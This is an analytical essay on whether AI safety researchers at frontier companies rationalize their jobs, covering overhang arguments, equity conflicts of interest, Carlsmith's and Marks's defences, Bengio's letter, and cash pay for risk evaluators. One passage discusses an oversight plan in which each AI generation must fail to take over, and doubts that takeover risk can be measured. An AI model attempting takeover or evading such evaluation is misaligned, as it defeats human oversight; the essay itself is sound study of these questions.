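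Ngo objects to these passages taken together. They support more investment, better training methods and wider public understanding of what AI can do, and other people used similar reasoning to support faster progress on algorithms. Each defence assumes that some other input will hold progress back, but if people speed up every input in turn, no input is left to hold it back. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is always whatever nobody in AI safety has decided to work on yet.

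The last candidate was hardware, since chip factories take years to build. Ngo thinks this defence has failed too. According to figures he cites, AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the world invests in producing oil and gas. Many of the same safety researchers now also take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI causes runaway progress by improving its own software, without more chips. If that is possible, a shortage of chips would not slow progress as the argument requires. Ngo does not expect this to happen, but he argues that people who do can no longer rely on the old justification.

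Ngo remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a potential overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to that overhang, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. The two positions conflict, but Ngo's account does not rule out that Altman changed his mind or came to care more about something else.

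### Was it reasonable at the time?

The argument has defenders in the comments on *What just happened?*. One thought Ngo had attacked the wrong version. Ngo's simple model of progress is that things take time, so earlier work lets people do more later. The defender agreed that speeding up brings every milestone closer, but said the intended benefit was slower progress at a given level of capability, whatever the date. On this view, months spent with almost dangerous models are especially valuable because researchers can study the real thing and politicians can see it.

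On this reading, a software-only singularity does not refute the argument. It would still run more slowly with fewer chips, so it would be better for it to start early. This answers Ngo's charge of incoherence fairly well. Another commenter accepted the logic but thought the timing had turned out almost as badly as possible, because AI will probably begin to improve itself within the next two or three years, just as spending on hardware is growing fastest. The first defender had already conceded a related weakness, that impressive AI attracts money for chips. If so, the example above can't assume that hardware doubles once a year regardless of what software researchers do.

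Others defended the original bet. One thought that companies would have raced to build chips whenever the AI boom began, and that a later boom would have been faster. Another, who used to find the argument extremely convincing, saw recent events as reasonable evidence against it. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and defends much of the work that Ngo criticises, said that the overhang arguments "seem bad or half-baked in retrospect".

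A half-baked argument can still be an honest error. Before the boom, a careful person could have expected hardware to grow at a steady pace whatever happened in software, and on that assumption the second case in the example is a real danger. Ngo similarly thinks there could have been good reasoning at the time behind a related claim, that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than the methods DeepMind preferred. But he finds it much more likely that people were mostly justifying what they already wanted to do.

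The advice people drew from the argument is better evidence for Ngo's suspicion than the argument's failure is. Someone who worries about unused hardware has as much reason to want fewer chips as to want faster software. One commenter does mention a half-serious proposal to "cull the GPUs", the chips that train AI, but in Ngo's examples people nearly always used the argument to defend speeding something up, often something they were working on. If they had been even-handed in worrying about overhangs, at least some of them should have recommended slowing down. However, Ngo chose the examples to make his case, and nobody has counted how often people used the argument to support speeding up or slowing down.

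Ngo also asked for a written version of the argument that its defenders would endorse, because he suspected that different people were defending different things. The first defender didn't know of a great one and thought Christiano's posts were probably the best available. The argument had influenced careers for years, but no one had written down in one place what would show it to be wrong.

### Whether intelligence helps

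Jan Kulveit belongs to ACS, the research group that got little credit for its restraint. In the same thread, he describes how incentives create an "epistemic distortion field", in which people find reasons to believe their actions are harmless or even helpful. He says high intelligence does not protect people from this, because "the justification engine just produces smarter justifications".

Kulveit thinks everyone rationalizes to some extent, but he is more worried that people's unspoken beliefs shift along with their stated ones. Hardly anyone decides to help kill everyone for a lot of money, but their picture of the world changes until the well-paid option looks acceptable, or even useful. Someone in this position isn't hiding anything, so if asked for her real reasons, she would give the ones she had published.

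If he is right, sincerity and introspection are poor tests. A crux with a date and an observable result would still have some value, because a researcher whose beliefs have drifted will tend to make predictions that are too favourable to her employer, and some of those predictions will turn out wrong.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought Kulveit's account lacked a feeling it should have conveyed. He wrote that he could very likely earn ten times his income by working on AI capabilities, but that he wanted to stay alive much more than he wanted a few million dollars. He thinks that for anyone who keeps this in mind, the obvious answer is to turn the job down. He accepts that this answer is sometimes wrong, but when people weigh the trade-off without seeming to feel drawn to it, he suspects they are looking for an excuse.

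Kulveit replied that most people cannot keep this up in a healthy way. He thought he, Wentworth and perhaps tens of other people he knows could do it fairly sensibly. He said those who force themselves often end up ruled by fear of doom, which he considers bad for them and their research. Wentworth granted that this describes most people. His own method is to notice when he is drawn to conventional status and treat it as a trap. He thinks others could learn this in principle, but in practice people seem to have to learn it from hard experience.

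They disagree less than it first appears. Both think that incentives sway most people and that a few resist, though Wentworth is more confident about the few. Outsiders cannot easily tell who has resisted, because someone whose beliefs had shifted might also report having resisted. Turning down a large salary is better evidence of resistance than saying one would turn it down.

Some people at the companies did resist a convenient argument. A popular safety justification for giving models access to the web was that models that can look things up will be more honest. One commenter, who had worked at OpenAI, recalled telling colleagues that this was obviously not a good justification. The commenter and the people who accepted it worked for the same company, so the company's incentives did not determine what everyone there believed.

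### How much rationalization was there?

Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, pressed Ngo on how he could know that people had been rationalizing on a large scale. Finnveden said Ngo could go through the arguments and show that any unbiased assessment would have found more downsides than benefits, which would require estimates of both. Or he could show that the arguments were so bad, or changed so much over time, that rationalization explained them better than honest reasoning did.

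Ngo agreed, but said that he could not do the first, because people rationalize mainly by appealing to counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate. He relied on the second. The arguments seemed skewed to him, and the people making them did not seem to revise them when they should have. His main example was Christiano's later defence of the work on RLHF. By Ngo's account, its original version did not mention ChatGPT, although ChatGPT had used the technique and set off a wave of investment. Finnveden was not convinced that this defence was a rationalization, and Marks thought that Christiano's arguments mostly looked solid in retrospect.

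When a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised an early paper on RLHF, Ngo said that this moved him a bit towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight. Someone else then added that Yudkowsky had been praising a follow-up paper, particularly its attention to what goes wrong when a model is trained too hard on human ratings.

Ngo also proposed to Finnveden a norm of treating appeals to very hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals as rationalizations by default. The norm would make an exception for people who have shown so much integrity that others can be confident they would report an employer's misconduct or criticise a boss's harmful research plan.

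Finnveden agreed that such reasoning is hard and that rationalization is probably not rare, but saw no great alternative. He would rather have many people do their best to work out what their actions will lead to, with some rationalization mixed in, than have norms strict enough to keep it out, because those norms would demand too much conformity and rule out too many plans that might be good. Ngo answered that the alignment community had driven a large part of capabilities progress while producing little meaningful progress on alignment, and that its members should find an alternative or "go sit on a beach somewhere". Finnveden thought that the community's good outweighed its harm by a clear margin, and that sitting on a beach would make things worse.

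Ngo had hoped to avoid the question of whether alignment research has done more good than harm, but the discussion returns to it. If the research has done much more good, a rule that discourages it would sacrifice a lot of valuable work, even if the rule also stops a lot of rationalization. Little would be lost if the research has mostly sped up AI. Deciding which is true requires estimating what would have happened without the research, which is the kind of claim Ngo wants people to distrust.

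The exception for integrity also has a practical problem. Kulveit pointed out that people become known for integrity by joining a company and leaving in protest. A more far-sighted person who never joined would probably go unnoticed. Under Ngo's norm, that person might have trouble earning the right to make an argument about counterfactuals.

### A charge that fits any argument

Anyone can be accused of rationalizing, whatever they say. If a researcher gives a weak reason for her job, a critic can say she is rationalizing badly. The critic can call a strong reason skilled rationalizing, and can answer a denial by saying that a rationalizer would deny it too. Critics who accept this reasoning never have to check whether her tests work.

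Yudkowsky wrote *The Bottom Line* as a caution for people examining their own thinking, and warned readers not to use it as a "Fully General Counterargument" against conclusions they dislike. A person can protect an old belief by calling every opponent a clever arguer. In the comments, he added that readers of someone else's article do need to know whether the writer has left out evidence on the other side. Omitting evidence is a narrower charge, and a critic can support it by producing the missing evidence.

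The charge also applies to those who make it. One commenter told Ngo that his contrarian essays had won him much status, and that he too might be following his incentives. Ngo partly agreed, saying the money and prestige he got from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of him and of the strategies he recommends, but he thought writing very honest retrospectives was a good idea regardless.

Another objection is that the dispute may be explainable without rationalization. A commenter who agreed that alignment researchers had sped up AI attributed most of the dispute to different starting assumptions. Somebody who expects AI systems to do 90% of the work of alignment will naturally worry less about making them more capable, so two honest people could reach opposite conclusions about the same project. This is plausible, but Kulveit's concern then applies to the assumptions, since incentives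 could also influence which ones people find believable.

Kulveit can accept most of these objections because his claim is about people in general. Even if most people's beliefs drift towards their incentives, a particular argument may still be right. He guesses that changing the incentives would be better than continuing to ask people to sacrifice themselves. Ngo does want to judge individuals, so he needs evidence that could count in their favor as well as against them. His suggestions include public criticism of an employer and retrospectives that try to be neutral about the writer's own mistakes. But he also decides what counts as such evidence. He gives Christiano some credit for writing about RLHF at all, then criticizes the result as too defensive. A reader who found Christiano's arguments sound would have no reason to call them defensive.

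## How researchers inside the companies answer the charge

The Anthropic staff who have defended their jobs most fully describe the pressures on them, sometimes in more detail than their critics do. They do not claim to be unbiased, but they argue that these pressures are not a good enough reason to leave.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The longest defence is Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He was about to start work on the document, often called a model spec, that describes how Anthropic's AI model, Claude, should think and behave. He thought this might be his best way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, but he was not confident, and he took the job partly to find out. He had written about AI companies from a distance for years and wanted to see how they worked.

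Carlsmith gives an argument against his own job. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their spec, and a better spec does nothing about those. It is easy to write "do not take over the world", but nobody yet knows how to build a powerful model that reliably obeys. He has some sympathy with this argument, but he answers that a model could also cause a catastrophe by obeying a badly written spec, as King Midas suffered by getting exactly what he asked for. Models may also fall somewhere between obeying and disobeying, where the wording could matter, and a good spec might help against people who want to use AI to seize power. He adds that specs may matter in ways he has not foreseen, and that his background suits the work.

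Researchers can check part of this by changing a spec and watching how the model's behaviour changes. They have no such test for whether specs will matter in unforeseen ways, a claim someone could make about almost any job at an AI company.

He also thinks Anthropic itself probably does more good than harm. A leading AI company can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and publishing the results, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He weighs this against its part in speeding up AI and intensifying the race. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this comparison can mislead because Anthropic's staff would have been doing something else. He is less sure of his conclusion than he would like to be, and he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right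 thing when that would cripple its business.

However, Carlsmith does not treat this question as decisive. He accepts that someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect, by default, to strengthen what it does. But one person's work can push the other way, as a doctor can do good in a badly run prison. Carlsmith says he knows several people worried about AI safety who work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there.

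The distinction is reasonable, but it makes his decision harder for anyone else to check. Outsiders can argue about Anthropic's overall effect from public evidence, but the effect of one employee, compared with what would have happened without him, is the kind of estimate Ngo trusts least. Carlsmith answers the public objections carefully, but he says that if he leaves, the most likely reason is that he could do better work elsewhere, and he chooses not to explain his thinking about those alternatives.

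Later in the essay, he puts the chance that the technology will destroy humanity's entire future in the double digits. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face that. He believes nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that a wiser world would not let any company try. The only justification he finds viable is that someone else may build it anyway, and he notes that people can easily abuse this argument when they just want to be part of the action. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

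These are awkward things for a new employee to publish. They count against the simplest version of the charge, that people who join AI companies persuade themselves the technology is safe. They do less to answer Wentworth, who suspects that people look for excuses to take attractive jobs, because someone can be frank about the danger and still overestimate his own part in reducing it.

Carlsmith expects the job to affect his views. He describes AI companies as possible echo chambers and says that people absorb the beliefs of those around them. He had already published many of his main views on AI, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic. But he refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', since he might learn something from them. Readers can compare his later views with his earlier writing, so they could notice if, for example,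 his estimate of the danger fell from 20% to 5%. They would still have to judge whether he had learned something or had just adopted his colleagues' beliefs.

### Whether an evaluator should own shares

A commenter asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking equity at all. The commenter argued that people who help evaluate a company's models should first make sure they would not lose a fortune by finding the models dangerous. The commenter thought that people with influence over risk assessment should ideally sell their other AI stocks too, but that an employer's shares mattered much more, because staff can do more to change the value of those shares.

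Another reader thought that anyone whom equity could sway was the wrong person for the job. The commenter who had raised the issue was more forgiving, arguing that even honourable people tend to rationalize when they face an ambiguous test result and a plausible argument for going ahead. In the commenter's view, people are so bad at measuring AI risk that an employee will probably find herself in that position and never face an obvious choice between her shares and the survival of humanity.

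In his reply, Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest was real and described two ways it could do harm. Equity might bias an employee into underrating a danger, or she might judge the danger correctly and still prefer the decision that protects her savings. He agreed that refusing equity would help with both problems, although an employee might still keep quiet to protect her salary. He also saw some value in outsiders knowing that she held no equity.

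He gave several reasons for taking the equity. He could donate a lot of the money, and he thought many people with similar values should be glad that some Anthropic staff had not refused equity, depending on how much those staff donated and to whom. He also wanted security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children. Some of these would help him do good, but he acknowledged that he was also giving weight to his own interests. He was unsure what norm would be best for safety staff, including whether companies should pay them in cash.

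He decided to accept the equity for now, assuming he stayed long enough for it to vest, and to keep discussing it with colleagues and friends. He might give it up later if his role or influence changed, or if he came to see the downsides differently.

Carlsmith's reply is harder to dismiss as rationalization than a purely altruistic one would have been, because he names the motive that a critic would otherwise have had to infer. But admitting to an interest does not remove it. His plan also leaves him to decide whether to give up the equity, even though he would lose money by doing so and the amount may have grown by then. He could have made the commitment clearer by naming a trigger, such as gaining a say over whether Anthropic releases a model.

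### Equity and the people around you

An Anthropic employee who holds equity answered the same challenge more bluntly. They gave several reasons for thinking that the equity hardly affected their decisions and that the good they could do with the money outweighed whatever bias the equity caused.

- They had found it easy to pledge half their equity to charity, and Anthropic's effect on the world mattered far more to them, compared with their own wealth, than that decision did.
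- When they argued inside the company for something that would cost it money, they did not notice their equity weighing on them, and were not sure they had ever thought about it in that setting.
- If the value of their shares really steered them, they would have put much more effort into reducing their taxes.
- Their own shares added little to their charitable stake in Anthropic, because colleagues with similar goals held vastly more.
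- Their social and professional surroundings distorted their thinking much more. They guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily mattered ten times as much.

A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so never having thought about money at work is poor evidence that money has no effect. Psychologists have studied this problem as the "bias blind spot". The employee agreed that outsiders should find the worry plausible. They thought their trust in themselves was justified, but that a stranger did not have enough evidence to share it.

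That describes the problem fairly. The employee may know things about their own conduct that readers cannot see, such as how often they have argued against a profitable decision. But a biased person and an unbiased one would probably both report noticing no bias, so a reader can learn very little from that report. The point about taxes is better because it concerns behaviour, but a person can be careless about tax forms and still dislike the thought that her employer is doing harm.

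The argument about colleagues' shares is stronger than it may look. The early employee in the donation example directs $80 million, or about 0.1% of the roughly $76 billion in estimated staff pledges and matches. If she cares only about what the charities achieve, and her colleagues would fund much the same ones, refusing her own equity would remove about a thousandth of her charitable interest in Anthropic's success. The other 99.9% would remain, and it would also affect an outsider who wanted the same charities funded. Refusing equity would therefore not cure this bias, but that is no reason to think the bias is small.

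The same is true of the point about social surroundings. The employee listed several pressures, including a stable, high-status job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of being in the know. If together these distort judgment ten times as much as equity does, company staff are more biased than a critic worried only about equity would think. Another commenter concluded that people should refuse the equity and also make an explicit plan for dealing with their friends' influence, and said that AI pessimists should make such a plan too.

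One commenter suggested a reason to keep some equity. An employee who asks colleagues to give up a profitable release might be more persuasive if she could tell them that it would cost her money too. The commenter thought this would work only inside the company. Outsiders often take even warnings of extinction as marketing, so a speaker with no stake would be more persuasive to them.

### What would change Marks's mind

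Marks took up Ngo's criticism directly, in the comments on *What just happened?*. His team at Anthropic works on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that are too hard for people to check unaided. He described himself as a central example of someone whom Ngo might want to persuade to change jobs, and set out an argument that could persuade him:

1. He makes decisions in much the same way as Christiano and Jan Leike, another researcher who worked on alignment at OpenAI.
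2. Their decisions made things worse.
3. Therefore he should change how he makes decisions.

He accepted the first step. When he read Ngo's account of Christiano's choices, he kept thinking that he would have done the same. He also said he would not escape the conclusion by arguing that this time would be different. Whether he accepted the conclusion therefore depended on the second step, and he was not convinced of it.

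This is the kind of crux that Ngo asks people to state. It is unusually open to challenge because Marks makes the case for his own career depend on the record of people whose work he does not control. If a critic showed that their research did more harm than good, Marks would have lost the argument by his own account.

Marks doubted that Ngo had shown this. He agreed that alignment research had made AI products more valuable, which had drawn in money and sped up progress in capabilities. He thought this was nearly inevitable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems, and fixing them improves the products. But he thought the essay lacked an equally careful account of the benefits. He wrote that AI systems could already cause a lot of havoc but mostly did not, that they reason in text people can read, and that they are somewhat useful on tasks whose answers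 are hard to score. He thought that building AI from language models had probably contributed to all of this.

Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but put most of it down to luck. Marks accepted that it was important to separate luck from useful work, but the two had no agreed way to do it, and Ngo said that a full answer would require the counterfactual comparisons he distrusts. Their disagreement was partly about who had the burden of proof. Marks saw no good reason to leave without a better case that the work had done harm, while Ngo wanted people to stop relying on hard-to-check counterfactual arguments.

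Some of the disagreement is about science and has little to do with anyone's motives. Ngo wants researchers to pursue deep understanding, as Darwin did when he studied birds and beetles that others found ordinary. Marks thinks that useful applications help researchers tell real insights from illusory ones, and that they should study simple methods before complicated ones. He argued that someone who tested an elaborate form of oversight without first trying RLHF could not tell whether its success came from the elaborate part or just from the human ratings it also used. A researcher could honestly believe this and, as a result, do the work that Ngo regards as suspect.

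Marks also explained the plan his work supports, in which each generation of AI must fail to take over and must be useful and trustworthy enough to help people make the next generation safe. Small improvements are valuable under this plan because each generation depends on the one before. Ngo objected that nobody has a reliable measure of how close an AI is to taking over, so a company could believe the plan was working until it failed. This objection is also relevant to motivated reasoning, because if supporters of the plan see every year without a disaster as success, very little could change their minds in time.

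### The publication test

Marks wanted to show that he was not doing his research mainly to help Anthropic beat its rivals. He suggested asking himself how he would feel if it were published. If he would be glad for every AI developer to have it, giving Anthropic an advantage is probably not his main aim.

He then volunteered that he had recently been publishing less, which he called "maybe a bad sign". He said much of the work was boring because it applied obvious techniques to Anthropic's own training system. Some of it involved confidential information about that system. Some also made models more commercially valuable, so to publish it he would have to fight colleagues who cared more about winning the commercial race or feared speeding up competitors.

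The test works well for the motive it addresses, and Marks reported an unflattering result about himself. But passing it does not show that the work is safe. A technique that speeds up every company would pass, and RLHF is an example of published research that helped make chatbots useful. The test also depends on how a researcher would feel, which outsiders cannot observe. If the company reported what share of a team's safety research was published within a year, outsiders could more easily observe that. Dull or confidential work would lower the share without implying a bad motive, but research withheld for its commercial value would suggest that the team's work and the company's business were becoming hard to separate.

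### Medics and weapons engineers

Ngo compared the field to Europe before the First World War. Leaders in each country could give fairly sensible reasons for building up their forces, such as a rival's colonies or a neighbour's growing strength, but together they made a catastrophe more likely. He wrote that in the AI race, the person at a crucial point often has a banner saying "SAFETY" above the desk and can fluently explain how their work calms things down.

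Marks replied that this was mainly a problem for people who want their own side to win. A medic, he said, can wish the war would stop and still treat the wounded. He thought the situation in AI was closer to a less comfortable example, that of an engineer who improves the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that this will also make the army better at fighting.

Ngo liked this and extended it. He imagined a group in 1905 that warns of a terrible war. Its warnings inspire governments to set up weapons laboratories, and some of its leaders go to work there to improve aiming. The weapons become so precise that they attract heavy investment, and improving them becomes the normal career for people who want to prevent the war. By then, Ngo argued, outsiders can no longer tell who is sincere, who is rationalizing and who is lying, and the group can no longer act together. He also thought a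 weapons engineer would find it hard to publish, as Marks had.

The analogy is useful because it does not require the engineer to be dishonest. Her improvements may save civilians in each battle. Whether she should stay depends on how many lives better aim saves and how much it prolongs or expands the war. Someone who counts only the lives saved in battle will find it easy to justify the job.

Marks took Ngo's concern to be that even if Marks's research is valuable, it lends credibility to the "AI safety" label, and a recruiter might tell candidates for harmful jobs that they would be supporting work like his. Marks thought this made a lot of sense. But he has a policy of writing about subjects he knows and not publicly denouncing or cheering for groups, because he wants readers to take his words at face value. Ngo said Marks's summary captured only part of his point, and that he cared more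 about whether people relied on a kind of reasoning that incentives easily distort.

Marks ended with career advice that would do little to help Anthropic recruit. He thought that speeding up a favourite AI company was very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world, and suggested working at independent research groups, government institutes or on company safety teams instead. He found it plausible that some safety researchers at companies should leave for the outside organisations. He also warned that AI company staff might select favourable evidence or exaggerate the good their company does when discussing careers, and advised people to be wary unless they had strong reason to trust the staff member. He thought it was generally better to discuss such decisions with thoughtful people who do not work for an AI developer. He said Anthropic's leaders generally respond to good arguments,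 but added that if they had tricked him, they would probably trick a newcomer too.

### The critics' own interests

If a salary can bias a company researcher, it can also bias someone whose salary depends on warning about AI. A commenter made this argument in early 2026 in a discussion about Mechanize, a start-up whose founders want AI to advance faster. The founders had criticised a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and a reader had accused them of motivated reasoning. The commenter replied that the same reasoning applied to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the commenter said paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. The commenter argued that if the two announced that the risk was low, MIRI would probably lose its donations, and their experience would not transfer to other work. The commenter was objecting that people made the charge against only one side,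 and did not claim that money had shaped anyone's views.

A former MIRI intern replied that these salaries were modest for the AI industry. The former intern said that an OpenAI researcher who works on catastrophic risks starts at $310,000 to $460,000, plus probably another $500,000 in equity, and that a founder of Mechanize could become a billionaire. Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google, so he could presumably return to a well-paid job. Kulveit valued the two men's experience at more than $1 million a year each, or perhaps tens of millions if they worked on capabilities. Others found this absurd, and one doubted that Yudkowsky had the technical skills for even a junior research job at an AI company.

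The rebuttal is right that a salary gives someone a financial reason to hold a belief only to the extent that they would earn less after abandoning it. A critic who earns $600,000 for warning about AI and could earn $1 million elsewhere gives up $400,000 a year by staying. A company researcher with $10 million in unvested stock would lose it by leaving unless a new employer agreed to replace it. On these figures, the company researcher has a financial reason to stay, while the critic has one to switch. But the critic's $1 million is a guess until someone offers it, and no salary would replace the reputation that a lifelong campaigner might lose by admitting that the danger was small.

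Yudkowsky replied that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his MIRI salary, which he understood was partly meant to let him speak or change his mind freely. He also pointed out that he had twice changed MIRI's direction. In 2001 he told its main funder, who had been supporting a rush to build advanced AI, that making it safe might be a problem in its own right. In the early 2020s he announced that technical alignment work would not be finished in time, and MIRI turned mainly to warning the public. The 2001 change is the better evidence, since it risked his main source of money. But both changes made him more worried about AI, so they are weaker evidence of how easily he could become less worried.

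Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, did not think money had much influence on Yudkowsky. He conceded that it was more plausible to suspect such influence in his own case, because he stood to gain far more. But he said he had publicly argued against AI risk long before he planned to start a company. Like the Anthropic employee, he thought friends and colleagues influence people's opinions more than money does.

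Ngo's position is unusual because money and prestige from one of the companies help him criticise them. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, he added that the strategies he recommends might have been right for his past self but that other people could overdo them. He didn't claim much credit for leaving OpenAI, since the main cause was the break-up of a team there and staying would have meant much less research freedom. He thought he deserved more credit for leaving DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, when he had less money and standing. He also doubted that he would have overcome his biases without seeing prestigious institutions fail up close and having "a bunch of money".

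This partly supports Carlsmith's hope that equity will give him independence. But while money a person already has can make it easier to speak out, unvested equity is a reason to wait.

### Whether it helps that everyone is biased

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who has written about bias among people who study AI risk, thinks nearly everyone in the debate is too confident. Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from about 1% to 99%, and he says people should be suspicious of any argument that implies many equally expert people are foolish. He thinks people are overconfident partly because they treat the opinions of those they respect as independent evidence, even though they chose whom to read and many of those people influenced one another. He says he liked people more once he began to see bias as a central cause of disagreement.

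Herd still favors some positions over others. He thinks such wide uncertainty about a possible extinction supports slowing down, if there is any way to do it, while working hard on alignment. He also agreed with a commenter that suspicion should have limits. Someone who has really understood the arguments on every side may sometimes be right to be confident, though less often than people think.

In the earlier example with invented figures, a researcher's persuasive defence of her job moves a reader from 50% to 53%. If an equally biased critic then publishes a persuasive attack, the reader returns to 50%. If instead only 30% of critics could write such an attack on a job that does good, the reader would end at 27%.

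Showing that critics are biased therefore helps company researchers, since it takes the reader from 27% back to 50%. But it does not answer the original charge, because it does not make the researchers' own defence any more informative. A reader who learns that both sides are biased should rely less on either side's judgment and more on evidence that anyone can check.

Bias of this kind can also arise among people who are all sincere. A Google DeepMind researcher defended colleagues there, saying that many of them entered the field because of arguments about AI risk and often worried aloud that their work was not focused enough on it. The researcher said it would be completely shocking if half of them were not highly motivated by reducing the risk. A critic replied that this was compatible with the charge, because the industry can contain plenty of genuine concern and still filter out people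 whose conclusions would interfere with business.

Suppose 1,000 researchers each honestly estimate how much good a company safety job would do. The true answer is none, and their estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low. The 500 who overestimate join the companies, while the other 500 stay outside and some of them become critics. Everyone at the companies then sincerely believes that the work does good, though nobody has rationalized anything. A reader who listened only to company staff or only to the critics would be misled, but the average of all 1,000 estimates would be about right.

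Averaging does not correct errors that both groups share. As one participant in the Mechanize discussion pointed out, people on every side have a financial reason to believe that AI is extremely important. Company researchers, independent safety organisations and campaigners for a halt would all lose money or attention if the public decided that AI was an ordinary technology. A reader who wants to test whether AI is that important will need at least some evidence from people who have no career in it.

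## The case for changing incentives instead of asking for reasons

If everyone in the debate is biased, one response is to reduce the biases. Some critics of the companies would focus less on asking researchers for better explanations and more on changing what they stand to lose.

People who favour changing incentives worry that large stakes can distort a conclusion without leaving an error for readers to find. Suppose a researcher is estimating the chance that a new model will cause a serious accident, and her company has promised to hold back any model above 5%. Her estimate depends on ten judgment calls, such as how long to keep looking for dangerous behaviour and whether one strange result was a fluke. An impartial person would arrive at 10%. She settles each call slightly in the company's favour, lowering the estimate by a tenth each time, so she arrives at 3.5% and the company releases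 the model. A reviewer could check all ten calls and find each one defensible.

A stated crux might eventually expose her, because accidents would turn out more common than she predicted. But such a record takes years to build, and a company may decide on a release within weeks. On this view, whether she would lose money by reporting 10% matters more than how well she can defend 3.5%.

### Bengio's letter

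Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, describes his own motivated reasoning in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, October 2026), a letter to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He says that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a fix in time. When ChatGPT came out, he realised that AI was much further along than he had assumed, and he decided to devote his life to reducing the risks.

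His story supports only part of the case for changing incentives, because the interest he names is love of the work, and no change to his pay would have removed that. He changed his mind after a public event that he couldn't explain away, which is roughly how a crux should work. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened much earlier.

Bengio asks company staff to reflect honestly on whether they want to join an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink, and says that those who truly prioritise safety should leave. He thinks safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that it must get there first because only it would use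 the technology morally. But he says he isn't judging those who stay, and concedes that they have "real reasons to continue", including far more information and resources than the public has.

Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that it lacks time "and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero has no shareholders, so nobody there will get rich from its stock, but its staff still have careers and reputations that depend on its approach. Critics doubt that the approach is technically sound, and think it may arrive too late to matter because the leading companies are moving so fast. A researcher who left Anthropic for LawZero would no longer have a financial reason to favour Anthropic's plan, but would have a professional reason to favour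 LawZero's.

### What each remedy would remove

Leaving a company ends a researcher's dependence on its salary and unvested shares, but it also ends her access. The alternatives in the table either change the terms on which she stays or assign the judging to someone else.

| Remedy | Interest it removes | Interests it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash instead of equity, at similar total pay | Gains from a rising share price | Salary, status, friendships, hopes for colleagues' donations | Cash for the company, a possible fortune for the researcher |
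| Lower pay for safety staff | Part of the financial reason to take the job | Fear of losing the job, status, friendships | Fewer strong applicants |
| Binding pledge to donate shares | Private spending from those shares | The wish for charities to receive more | Personal wealth |
| Selling shares (divestment) | The stake in shares already owned | Unvested shares and salary | Tax and any later gains |
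| Evaluation by outsiders | Salary and equity from the company | The need for its permission to run tests | Less inside knowledge |
| Screening applicants | None, but it may select people whom money sways less | Every interest of those it admits | Good candidates who answer frankly |

### Changing how companies pay safety staff

Adam Scholl, who later asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity, proposed in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024) that AI companies pay their risk evaluators in cash instead of equity. He wrote that nearly everyone whose job is to sound the alarm at an AI company could lose huge sums by doing so.

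One commenter put the pay of mid-level engineers and researchers at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity of 1,000 such people would cost about $600 million a year. But few of them evaluate risk, and replacing the equity of 50 evaluators would cost about $30 million a year, which a company with Anthropic's revenue could easily afford. The researchers might lose more, because cash equal to the value of a stock grant on the day of the offer does not grow with the company. An early Anthropic employee who took the cash would have missed the gains that made many colleagues rich.

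The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Scholl's clearest examples were the company's leaders and the safety staff who test its models. Leaders are the hardest case because they have unusually large amounts of equity and influence, as Carlsmith points out. If an evaluator with no shares reports a 10% risk to an executive with billions in stock, the executive's conflict of interest can still determine the outcome.

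An evaluator paid in cash could also be less persuasive because she doesn't share her colleagues' losses. A commenter on Scholl's post passed on a related argument, that colleagues are more likely to respect a costly decision from someone they see as one of their own. Scholl thought this was backwards, because an evaluator should estimate the risk objectively and the company should respond in ways it has set out beforehand. If the response depends on how loyal she seems or how much money she gave up, the company's risk management is broken. The commenter agreed and still favoured cash, but did not expect to see a system that worked.

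Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity could make them more honest without making the company safer, if colleagues become less likely to act on their alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that evaluators with equity raise a necessary alarm 60% of the time and colleagues act on 70% of those alarms. The company then acts on 42% of the dangers. If evaluators with cash raise the alarm 80% of the time but colleagues act on only half of those alarms, the company acts on 40%.

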